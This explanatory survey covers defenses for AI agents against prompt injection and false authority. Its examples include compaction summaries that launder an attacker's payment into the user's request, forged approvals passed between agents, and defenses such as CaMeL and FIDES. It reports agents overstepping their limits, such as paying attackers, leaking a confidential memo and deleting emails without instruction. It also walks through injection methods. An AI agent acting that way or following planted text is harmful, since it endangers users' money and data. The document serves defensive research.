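Many tests of agents use tools that researchers built for the purpose, which may lack the permission checks and confirmation steps of real software. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead used ten independently developed open-source applications, including an online shop, an email assistant and a banking assistant. Each of its 46 scenarios has a security policy and a program that checks whether a violation actually occurred.

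The study evaluates automated attack services, not the agents. Four services each made three attempts at every scenario, and between 21.0% and 25.4% of each service's runs produced a violation. Together they succeeded at least once in 18 of the 46 scenarios. Their failure in the other 28 doesn't show that those applications are safe, because a better attacker might have succeeded. But eight of the applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and older model, so current models might resist more of the attacks.

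In seven scenarios, every service succeeded every time. The shopping agent bought something outside its assigned category, and an agent in a team chat removed a member and deleted an audit message. These agents had the tools for legitimate reasons, and the violations were in what they bought or whose instructions they followed.

The banking assistant was one of three applications in which no attack succeeded. In one run, however, a note on an invoice led it to choose the wrong payee. It then asked the user to confirm the payment, and the test ended there with no money sent. Zhou and colleagues correctly count this as a failed attack, but it came close to succeeding. The assistant asked for confirmation because its system prompt told it to, and a model can disregard such an instruction but not a gate.

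A case from Clawith, an office application with several agents, shows how an existing permission can expose private data. One agent served the ordinary members of a group, and another held a management-only memo about a planned merger. The first agent could contact the second, but members couldn't. When a member claimed to have approval, the first agent didn't verify this before obtaining the memo's confidential details and posting them to the group.

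This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, with a messaging permission in place of the compiler's license. The application checked whether one agent could write to the other, but not whether the member behind the request was entitled to the answer. Only one of 12 runs of this scenario succeeded in the study's main tests, so the failure is possible but hasn't been shown to be common.

### Limits of any policy

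Nobody can list every allowed value in advance, especially when users give agents underspecified tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) classified the 60 user tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended work in software development, shopping and daily life. It found that 18 tasks fully specified what the agent should do, while 30 left some value open, as "pay the rent" does. The other 12 also left the choice of action open, as when a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in an email.

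This is a serious problem for policies derived from the request alone, but less serious for policies that can also use other trusted records, such as a list of approved payees. A policy can also set a range or a ceiling without naming an exact value. The 12 tasks with no specified action are harder because the request contains almost no information the policy can use.

Tight policies also block useful work. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that nearly all defenses with almost perfect scores on earlier benchmarks struggled on its tasks. When Li and colleagues tested seven defenses on AgentDyn, including DRIFT, all performed poorly. Prompt-based methods let through more than 35% of attacks, while most of the others blocked too much. CaMeL, a system that fixes the agent's plan and the movement of data in advance, completed no tasks. *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each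 set of tasks, so it may have failed partly because it lacked suitable policies.

Controls that make legitimate work difficult are inconvenient, and OpenAI's guide warns that they can also push users toward tools with less oversight. If a company blocks its own agent too often, employees may paste customer records into one the company doesn't control. This favors strict checks on the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and looser checks on the rest.

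Even a gate that works perfectly can enforce the wrong policy. A gate that checked only vendors and amounts would let OpenAI's hypothetical invoice agent renew the subscription. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. If a user asks an agent to choose and buy a product, a misleading review can steer it toward one seller, and the purchase will satisfy every rule.

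*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a translation of the user's words into a formal policy is correct only if the two agree about every call in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the words are ambiguous. For example, an instruction not to share sensitive data doesn't specify which data is sensitive. Existing systems mostly use a language model to translate and don't verify the result. The paper suggests restricting the form of both the request and the policy to make checking more reliable.

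Even when a written policy is wrong, it has an advantage over a model's judgment because people can read it and correct it. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the user can find the rule that allowed it and remove it. The paper also points out that removing permissions from a policy can't allow anything it previously refused, as long as the enforcement stays the same. A retrained model, by contrast, may learn to reject one forged letter but accept another that the old version would have rejected.

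## Who said it: attribution across summaries and relayed messages

Progent and similar systems derive an agent's permissions from the user's request, so they have to distinguish the user's words from the rest of the context. This is easy at the start of a session, when the context contains little besides the developer's instructions and the user's message. It gets harder once a model has summarized the conversation or another agent has relayed a message.

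### Attribution, authority and truth

Attribution is the record of which principal wrote which words. Even with a perfect record showing that the landlord wrote a letter, the rent assistant would still have to determine whether the landlord has the authority to decide the matter and whether the letter is true.

The right to decide something is separate from accuracy, and it may cover one matter but not another. A landlord can normally choose which account receives the rent, but usually can't raise the rent just by writing that it has gone up. A user who has the right to choose the account can still mistype its number and send the money to the wrong place. An impostor's letter might give the landlord's real account number, even though the impostor had no right to decide anything.

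In 1993, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, introduced a notation for part of this. They wanted to explain how one principal comes to believe that another is making a request, either for itself or on someone else's behalf. In their notation, "A says s" means that principal A makes statement s. Principal B "controls" s if B's word is enough for the system to accept it:

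(B says s) → s

In the later slides *Calculi for Access Control*, Abadi assigns "Who says s?" to authentication and "Is principal A trusted on statement s?" to access control. Answering both questions does not establish whether s is true. If the landlord controls the choice of account, the system accepts the landlord's statement even if it contains a mistyped digit.

The notation also covers messages that pass through someone else. "A speaks for B" means the system treats whatever A says as if B had said it. "A quoting B" means A reports B's words, as when a server passes on Alice's request. The server's report that Alice wants a file deleted is weaker than a request directly from Alice, and the system should treat them alike only if it has a reason to let the server speak for her.

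A statement's authority also depends on what it is used for. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that an hour is free but not that the user wants to book it. An agent that booked a meeting because of the tool's output would be acting without authority, even though the output is true and correctly attributed.

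### How a summary takes the place of the user's request

In compaction, a model summarizes the earlier part of a long session, and the agent continues from the summary. An example in OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction* sets the threshold at 200,000 tokens. The summary typically covers what the user asked, what the tools returned and what remains to be done, so it mixes text from several sources.

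*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects request-derived authorizers such as Progent, which look for the request in the latest user message. Claude Code puts the summary there with the user role, and so does Codex when it compacts locally. The summary replaced the user's request in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. They set both products to compact unusually early, but this should affect only how often compaction happens, not where the summary goes. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and LangChain, also inserts the summary as a user message.

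In the paper's main example, Progent protects a banking agent:

1. The user asks how much they spent in March.
2. The agent reads the list of transactions, one of which contains an outsider's request for a payment.
3. The agent proposes the payment. Progent refuses it, because a question about spending doesn't call for one.
4. The harness compacts the session, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work.
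5. When the session continues, the authorizer derives a new policy and reads the summary as the user's request. The new policy allows exactly one payment, to the outsider's account.

No component malfunctioned. The compactor accurately recorded that a payment had been blocked, the policy-writing model wrote a narrow policy for the request it received, and the software enforced that policy. In the notation of Abadi and colleagues, the summary is the compactor quoting the user. The harness treats the compactor as speaking for the user, although the user never agreed to this.

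To check that the summary's position caused the change, the researchers kept the banking sessions the same and varied what the authorizer received where the user's request normally goes.

| Text in the place of the user's request | Policy allowed something new | Policy named the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| A short message asking the agent to continue | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
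| The summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| The summary without the planted text | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

When the researchers supplied the same summary as a tool's result, it changed none of 28 policies. The samples are small and an older model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the summaries, but the contrast is hard to explain by anything except where the summary was placed. The table also shows that even a summary with nothing hostile in it loosens the policy.

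The researchers chose to derive a new policy for every request. Progent's own integrations derive one per session, and the summary can't change a policy fixed at the first request. But a fixed policy doesn't adapt when the user moves to a new task. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. A long-running assistant therefore needs a way to update its permissions, and each update depends on identifying which words are the user's.

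### When the user has already named the payee

The user in the banking example never mentioned a payee, so the result might depend on the vague request. Fei and colleagues therefore tested a case much like the rent letter, in which the user gives the landlord's correct account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

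Two recent models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, wrote 320 summaries of such sessions. When GPT-4o derived policies from these summaries, 290 of the policies (91%) allowed a payment to the attacker's account. When GPT-5.5 derived policies from the same summaries, 189 (59%) did. When either model worked from the user's own messages, none of its 80 policies allowed the payment. The summaries recorded the notice's account next to the user's without making clear that only one of them came from the user.

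A policy that allows a bad payment does harm only if the agent proposes that payment. In a further test, GPT-5.4 mini read the summary and acted under the resulting policy. It paid the attacker's account in 33 of 80 sessions.

When the notice contained an instruction to the agent, all 159 summaries that kept the account also flagged it as suspicious, and no policy allowed the payment. When the notice merely stated an account number, only 30 of 319 summaries flagged it. These flags affect the policy. In an experiment with other summaries, the researchers added only a sentence warning that the account might come from an injection, and the share of policies that named the account fell from 61% to 39%.

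Omitting the attacker's account from a summary does not always block the payment, because a policy can allow a payment without naming the payee. Of 1,472 summaries from several compactors, 918 omitted the attacker's account, address or link, and none of the resulting policies named it. But of 410 banking policies based on summaries without the account number, 78 still allowed the attacker's payment, usually because they did not restrict the recipient.

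### How much text alone can show

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system whose only evidence of who wrote each part of its input is the text itself. A compactor followed by a model that writes policies is such a system.

Suppose the system reads a notice with a new account number. Let p_G be the probability that it allows a payment to that account when the notice is genuine, and p_F the probability when the notice is forged. Let G and F be the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. Then

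p_G − p_F ≤ TV(G, F),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if genuine and forged notices are statistically identical, and 1 if some test can always separate them.

The proof relies on the fact that the system must treat identical texts the same way, whether the landlord or the impostor sent them. Its acceptance rates for the two senders can therefore differ only because some texts are more common from one than from the other. The total variation distance is the largest difference in acceptance rates that any rule can achieve.

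For example, suppose that 90% of genuine notices and 70% of forged ones quote the correct reference number for the tenancy, and that they are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.2. If the system accepts 90% of genuine notices, the bound gives

0.9 − p_F ≤ 0.2, so p_F ≥ 0.7.

It has to accept at least 70% of the forgeries. A rule that accepts exactly the notices with the right reference number accepts only 70% of them, so the bound can't be improved. A rule that accepts only 10% of forgeries can accept at most 30% of genuine notices.

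These acceptance rates don't mean that most accepted notices are forged. If one notice in a hundred is a forgery, the rule in the example accepts 0.7 forgeries for every 89.1 genuine notices, so fewer than 1% of the notices it accepts are forged. An attacker can raise that share by sending more forgeries.

A better compactor or prompt can bring a system closer to the bound but not past it. The attacker also influences the distance, since a forgery that perfectly imitates genuine notices reduces it to zero. The theorem helps explain why models flagged instructions so much more often than account numbers. Landlords' notices rarely contain instructions to an AI agent, but many contain account numbers. The model that wrote the policies also mattered, since the 91% and the 59% came from the same summaries.

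A system can avoid the bound if it has information about the source that the text's author can't fake. Before compaction, message roles provide some of this information by separating the user's words from a tool's results. But they don't distinguish a genuine letter from a forged one, since both arrive through the same mail tool.

### Giving the authorizer the user's own words

Fei and colleagues propose a repair that gives the agent and the authorizer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, which it needs to continue the work, but the authorizer reads only the user's exact words. The system guarantees this with message authentication codes, short tags that only someone with a secret key can compute for a given text.

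1. **On arrival**, the harness tags each of the user's messages. The tag covers the text, its source, the session and the message's number in the session.
2. **At compaction**, a trusted program copies the tagged messages unchanged and adds another tag to the whole list, in order. The compactor can summarize the rest for the agent.
3. **Before deriving a policy**, a gate checks the tags, the order and whether the list contains every message the harness has tagged so far. If everything matches, it passes these messages to the model that writes the policy. Otherwise, the new policy allows no calls at all.

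The tags exclude words the user never wrote. The check on order prevents an old request, such as last month's rent payment, from counting as a new one. The check on completeness catches a missing message, such as one canceling the payment. The paper proves that the policy writer receives either the user's complete messages or nothing, provided that the harness identifies the user's messages correctly and keeps its keys out of the agent's reach. An attacker may still be able to stop the work by making a check fail, but a late rent payment is easier to fix than a theft.

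The researchers tested the gate in 40 attacked sessions from AgentDojo. GPT-4o mini was the agent.

| Policy derived from | Agent reads | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
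| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, without compaction | Full transcript | 2 | 27 |

With the gate in place, no attack succeeded when the agent read a summary. One attack succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but it had also succeeded without compaction. The gate can't correct a request that was too open from the start. In a few sessions where the user hadn't specified a recipient, its policies still allowed the attacker's payment.

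In this test, moving the summary to a tool result worked about as well as the gate. The two differ when an earlier message matters. In the rent sessions, an authorizer that read only the final request never restricted the recipient, because the user had given the landlord's account in an earlier message. The gate kept that message, and its policy blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

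OpenAI has deployed a simpler form of the same idea in Codex. A reviewer called Guardian compares consequential actions with what the user authorized, and since October 15, 2026, it has attributed summaries to the assistant. The researchers tested the versions from before and after this change with a summary that falsely credited the user with a payment request. The old version approved 5 of 33 payments and the new one approved none. According to its documentation, OpenClaw takes a similar precaution when it passes conversations to Codex, keeping summaries "quoted as prior context, separate from the current request".

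Such labels are enough as long as one program keeps the user's messages where the agent can't change them. In that setting, the researchers' own version of the filter gave the policy writer exactly the same text as the gate did. The cryptographic tags are needed when the record passes through files that the agent can edit, because a label in such a file is text that the agent can edit too.

The gate can't separate genuine instructions from forged ones when the user leaves the decision to a document. Suppose the user asks the assistant to make whatever change the landlord's letter requests. The user's words are authentic but don't contain the account number. When the researchers tested requests of this kind, GPT-4o's policies based on the user's messages never allowed a payment to the notice's account, and GPT-5.5's allowed one in 8 of 80 cases. The models wrote these policies without seeing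 the notice, so they would have blocked a genuine notice just as often. To accept genuine letters and refuse forged ones, the system would have to authenticate where the letter came from, for instance with a digital signature. The gate can also fail when the user pastes the letter into the chat, because it treats pasted text as the user's own.

### When the source is right but the permission is wrong

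Summaries can change what an agent treats as permitted, even without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a case from February 2026. The owner of an email agent had told it to confirm before acting, but compaction removed that instruction. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

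To study such errors, the researchers built simulated company histories in which permissions change over time. In one, a manager allows a buyer to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a record in the company's business software lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The model that maintains the agent's memory treats this as a change to the permission, and the agent orders $6,000 of refreshments. The record is genuine and may describe the caterer correctly, but it does not authorize the buyer to order refreshments.

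Seven models maintained memories like this one in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When they updated a structured record step by step, the memory wrongly permitted up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests, depending on the field. Once the memory contained a false permission, the acting models acted on that permission in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers substituted a correct memory and changed nothing else, the acting models took an unauthorized action in only 1 of 390 trials.

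Much of the problem came from updating summaries without rereading the original messages. When models updated a structured record by reading only its previous version and the latest events, 27.7% of unauthorized requests led to unauthorized actions on average. When models read the full history at once, the figure was 0.8%. This is a reason to keep the original messages and reread them when permissions matter, though rereading takes more computation and a history may be too long to reread every time.

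One defense based on attribution kept a recorded permission only if every source cited for it was entitled to grant permissions. It cut the rate of unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut the share of authorized requests that the agents completed from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter discarded valid permissions whose records also cited a colleague. It also let through permissions that came from the right manager but that the memory had recorded too broadly or failed to revoke. An authorizer therefore has to check who granted a permission, what it covers, and whether it still applies.

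A memory can also lose the source altogether. Zhan and colleagues compared histories that differed only in whether a statement came from the user or from somewhere else, such as a third party's report. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the memories gave at least some statements more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it saved none of the statements that lacked the user's authority.

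*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes the same process with an unverified claim about someone's promotion. A memory system saved the claim as a dated fact, and an agent then granted that person access to restricted material. The paper recommends recording claims in their original wording so that hearsay can still be recognized. Results from Zhan and colleagues support this. When they told models to keep a particular statement, the models inflated its authority in 55.8% of cases. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement, the rate fell to 9.9%, with almost no loss of content.

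In a test that ran from conversation to action, each memory carried a separate label showing what it could authorize. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agents completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without the labels. The benchmark made labeling fairly easy, because authority depended on whether the user, the assistant or a tool had supplied the statement. The caterer's case would need finer rules, since a manager can have authority over one purchase and not another.

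### Messages passed between agents

Systems with several agents have more places where a message can gain authority it shouldn't have. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three relations that designers may confuse: who can deliver a message to whom, whose approval an action requires, and who can ask a tool to carry it out.

In their example, a company has not approved a $100 expense claim, but one agent forwards a message saying that it has. Forwarding the message doesn't make that agent an approver. Another agent can ask the payment tool to pay, but having access to the tool doesn't make the claim approved either. The tool therefore requires digital signatures from the designated approvers on this particular claim, within a time limit, as proof of approval.

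The paper measures how hard it would be to obtain a valid proof of a false claim. Let Q_x be the collection of groups whose signatures are enough to authorize action x. The authority cut is the size of the smallest such group:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q in Q_x.

If any manager can approve an expense, the cut is 1, and an attacker needs to compromise only one manager. If the company requires two of three managers, the cut is 2. The measure assumes that each signer controls a separate key, that nobody can forge a signature, and that honest signers don't approve false claims without support. If the three managers share a password, the cut is 1 in practice, even if the policy requires two approvals.

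The cut doesn't indicate how an agent will behave. In one experiment, researchers gave four models false claims with invalid proofs and recorded what the models requested and what the tool executed. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action, such as a payment, in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The tool executed none of the requests because it checks every proof with ordinary software and rejects any invalid one. Counting only requests in a safety test would make two of these systems look dangerous, while counting only executed actions would hide how much they depend on the tool's check.

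Better attribution can also make an agent more willing to act on a false claim. In a smaller experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated source that had been given authority to approve. When the claim was false, Claude and Nemotron chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often if it came from the authenticated source. The increase was similar when the claim was true. The models couldn't see whether a claim was true, so the signature made them more confident but didn't help them distinguish true claims from false ones.

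A message's route affected the models' actions less than changes to its wording. When the researchers varied the route but kept the final text the same, none of 27 comparisons showed a large difference in the models' actions. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons showed a large difference. But no such difference recurred in three or more models, so the study doesn't identify a generally safer arrangement.

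A false claim can pass even a perfect signature check. The researchers gave Llama false claims with different numbers of compromised signers. When there were too few to produce a valid proof, no false claim led to an executed action. Once there were enough, every false claim did. The formal results cover only Llama, partly because the researchers excluded models that didn't behave as expected in pilot tests, so the 100% isn't an estimate of how often agents would act on such claims. But the tool's part in the result doesn't depend on the model, because the tool checks who signed a claim and can't check whether it's true.

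Requiring more signers makes a false proof harder to obtain, but it may also hold up legitimate work. In another experiment, under a two-of-three rule, Claude went ahead in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true.

More signatures also add little if the signers rely on the same evidence. Suppose two agents must approve any change to the landlord's account, and both check the user's mailbox. A single forged letter could persuade both to sign, without the attacker needing either agent's key. The authority cut would still be 2, because the measure assumes that honest signers don't approve unsupported false claims. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, sets a stricter condition for acting on information from an untrusted source. Either the user must authorize that specific action, or two independent trusted sources must confirm the information. A company's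 own supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would count as two sources, but two copies of the same web page would not.

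## Tracking what untrusted text has influenced

A signature can show who sent a letter, but the payment the rent assistant proposes contains only an amount and an account number. By then, the number has passed through a mail search and a language model. A check outside the model therefore needs some way to trace which texts affected the payment call.

### What it means to have no influence

Let u stand for everything the system trusts, such as the user's request, the developer's instructions and the user's own records. Let x stand for the untrusted text, and A(u, x) for the list of tool calls that the system executes, with all their arguments. The untrusted text has no influence on the agent's actions if

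A(u, x) = A(u, x′) for every x and x′.

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. They also use the term for secrecy, where changing a secret must not change anything an outsider can see. Because language models choose tokens partly at random, anyone comparing runs has to hold those random choices fixed or compare the probabilities of each list of calls.

The rent assistant fails the test because a letter with a different account number would lead to a different payment. An assistant that takes the account from the user's list of payees passes, as long as the letter can't affect whether it pays or how much.

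Experiments can reveal influence but can't rule it out, because the definition covers every letter that anyone could write. A guarantee has to come from how the system lets data move. Noninterference also doesn't distinguish harmful influence from useful influence. For example, if the landlord really has changed banks, the user wants the letter to change the payment.

### Integrity labels

An integrity label on a piece of data shows how far the sources that influenced it are trusted. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) trace the method to the 1970s. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper ordered labels and let information flow only in permitted directions. K. J. Biba's 1977 report applied labels to trustworthiness, so that low-integrity data can't influence actions that require higher integrity.

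The main rule is that a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input. With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, a value computed from v₁, …, vₙ gets the label

I(result) = min(I(v₁), …, I(vₙ)).

The rent payment combines an amount from the user (labeled 1) with an account number from the letter (labeled 0), so its label is 0. If the payment tool requires a label of 1, the system blocks the call.

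The rule also applies to a language model's output. A summary of an untrusted email is untrusted, however confident its wording. An account number from that email therefore stays untrusted after the agent's context is compacted or another agent includes it in a report.

A label can also name everyone who could have written the data, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes. If Alice or Bob could have written one text, and Bob or Carol could have written another, a text that combines the two gets a label with all three names.

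Choices need labels too. Suppose a plan says to pay $1,300 if the landlord's letter announces an increase, and $1,200 otherwise. Both amounts come from the user, but the letter determines which one the assistant pays. Girrens and Wang therefore apply the condition's label to every action that depends on it.

### One label for the whole context

David C relays a rule that came from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model reads a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. Integrity labels lead to much the same rule if the system treats the agent's whole context as one value. Once a stranger's letter is in the context, the context is untrusted, and so is every call the model proposes after that. The letter stays in the context, so the agent doesn't regain its privileges until it starts with a new one.

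Costa and colleagues tested this approach by running GPT-4o on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, with a policy that refused most consequential calls once the context was untrusted. The policy reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero. But when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell by more than half in three of the four task groups. It fell only slightly for travel tasks, because the policy let many of their tools run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked no private information.

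### Two models instead of one

If reading untrusted text costs the agent its privileges, one solution is to have a different model do the reading. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that can't. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them. A request to summarize the latest email would go like this:

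1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model reads only the names, so nothing in the email can give it instructions. As an exception, Willison allowed the quarantined model to return a choice from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is one of them.

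Willison called the solution "pretty bad", partly because it makes software harder to build and fails if a single mistake leaks untrusted text to the privileged model. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and hostile text in the notes can make it return someone else's. The rent assistant could likewise follow a correct plan to find the letter, extract the account number and pay, and still send the money to the impostor.

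### The rent payment in CaMeL

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind researchers' own design, addresses this weakness by adding labels to the values. The privileged model converts the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, before any untrusted text arrives. For the rent, with the amount taken from the user's request, the program might be:

```
letter = search_mail("landlord rent")
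account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", letter)
pay(account, amount=1200)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from:

1. It searches the mailbox and marks `letter` as untrusted, because anyone can send mail.
2. It gives the letter to the quarantined model, which returns the false account number. The interpreter marks `account` as untrusted too, because it came from `letter`.
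3. Before running `pay`, it checks the policy for that tool. The policy requires a trusted recipient, so the payment stops here.

Willison and the CaMeL paper call these marks "capabilities", but they are closer to integrity labels than to Hardy's capabilities. They describe a value's source and who may read it, but don't give a program that holds them the right to use anything.

No component had to detect that the letter was forged. A payment based on a genuine letter would be blocked at the same line, and could then proceed only through endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, the user could call the landlord on the number in the lease, confirm the new account, and approve it for rent payments. The endorsement should cover only that account number, and only for rent payments. Endorsing the whole letter would also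 mark everything else in it as trusted, such as a claim that the rent had gone up.

An endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it. CaMeL can ask the user to approve an unknown recipient, but a user who approves the account because the letter looks right repeats the assistant's mistake. If the account is already in the user's payee list, the program can read it from that list without an endorsement.

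CaMeL also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model receives the user's request but not the contents of the mailbox, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's device. The main burden is writing and maintaining the policies. Willison, after two decades in application security, finds such policies hard to think through and worries about leaving them to ordinary users.

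### Hiding text and limiting answers

CaMeL fixes its program in advance, so the agent can't change its plan after reading something unexpected. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model continue planning as results arrive but hides the untrusted parts. The model receives variable names in place of an email's subject and body. This keeps the context trusted, and the model can still pass a variable to another tool. Policies can treat each argument differently, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but accepting untrusted text in its body.

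Sometimes the model has to know what a document says before it can choose the next step. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to look for a meeting request in recent emails and create a calendar event if it finds one. In FIDES, an isolated model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. A policy can endorse this untrusted answer, letting the planner act on it, because it carries only one bit of information. The email's author can still cause a meeting to appear in the calendar, but can't use the answer to pass new instructions to the planner.

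A 2025 paper on design patterns, which Willison summarizes, describes a similar arrangement for an agent that sends the month's invoices to the accounting department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant. A hostile file might be sent along with the invoices, but it couldn't change where they are sent.

An eight-digit account number carries too much information for this method. It can take 10⁸ values, or about 26.6 bits, and one of them is the impostor's account. The isolated model could safely send the planner a yes-or-no answer on whether the letter announces a new account, and the assistant could then ask the user what to do.

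Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with the agent that has one label for its whole context. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack:

| AgentDojo tasks | No checks | One label for the context | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

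Hiding text recovered part of the loss in every category except travel, where the model often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures were by design. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, which blocks the payment.

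For this test, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That made labeling easier than it would be for a real agent, because nobody who deploys one has a list of future attacks. The researchers also left the restriction to yes-or-no answers out of the tested version, because most of the tasks didn't need it.

### Influence without a copy

Labels tend to spread, a problem usually called label creep. In an ordinary program, a condition affects only the branch it controls, so the label can end there. *Trident* (2026) points out that an agent that plans again after every result has no such end point, so each new decision inherits the labels of everything the agent has read. A more exact system would need to identify which inputs affected a model's output, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open research problem because the model mixes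 them all. Costa and colleagues mention a partial solution in which the system finds the messages that mattered to a response and regenerates it from those alone.

Untrusted text can change what an agent does without appearing in its tool calls, so searching the calls for words from that text can miss its influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that normally runs code based on what it finds on the web. A false notice in a search result leads it to send its research to an outside server instead. The notice changes which tool the agent uses, even if none of the stolen research came from the notice.

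NeuroTaint examines records of an agent's actions afterward. It first looks for traces of the outside text in a tool call, including paraphrases. If it finds none, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call if the text had been neutral. This resembles the definition of noninterference, but it compares the original text with only one replacement and doesn't rerun the agent. NeuroTaint also stores the sources of saved notes, so it can connect a report to a document the agent read days earlier.

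Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, in half of which outside text influenced a sensitive call. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for their version of FIDES. They built the scenarios themselves, around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint is designed to detect. They also report that FIDES missed the redirected research, but the original FIDES design would treat any call proposed after the model had read the search result as untrusted. The comparison is therefore better evidence about auditing than about blocking, since NeuroTaint can't stop a payment and can only help investigators find out what caused it.

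### Checking the whole plan in advance

Another way to limit the spread of labels is to finish planning before the agent reads anything. In SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, the planner writes one complete plan for each request, in a small language with only six kinds of steps. Ordinary software then traces the labels through every value and branch. If any step would break a policy, the system rejects the plan before running any tools. The planner doesn't get a second attempt, so hostile text can't influence a series of revisions.

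SPA extends this protection to later sessions. In one example, a user asks on Monday for details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday asks the agent to pay the invoice. On Tuesday the planner receives a description of the stored invoice but not its contents. When the plan retrieves the account number, its label from Monday is still attached, so the system blocks its use in the payment.

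With label checks on, no attack succeeded in 949 runs on AgentDojo. When there was no attack, the agent completed only 29.0% of tasks with the checks on, compared with 53.0% with them off. The checks rejected about half of all plans, usually because a plan passed a tool's untrusted result to a more sensitive tool.

Fixing the plan had already reduced attacks to 0.4%, so the labels prevented only four more. But the test mostly used planted instructions, which a fixed plan ignores. The labels would matter much more against a false account number, which changes a value but leaves the plan intact. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could recover some of the lost tasks through separate labels for each field, or through endorsement after an explicit check.

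### Tasks that depend on what a document says

Neither CaMeL nor SPA can easily handle a request such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", because the plan depends on the email. Two systems from 2026 try to let documents affect the plan without giving whoever wrote them full control.

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) widens the trust boundary during the task. At the start, the system trusts only the user's request. Each time a tool returns content, a small trained model splits it into passages and keeps those the task needs, based on the request and the passages already accepted. On AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks on which CaMeL completed almost nothing, ATrust reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 37.8% to 4.4%. The agent completed 61.1% of tasks under attack, up from 55.5% without the defense. In a test with the smaller GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded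 3.6% of the time against the full system and 14.0% of the time when it judged every passage against the original request alone.

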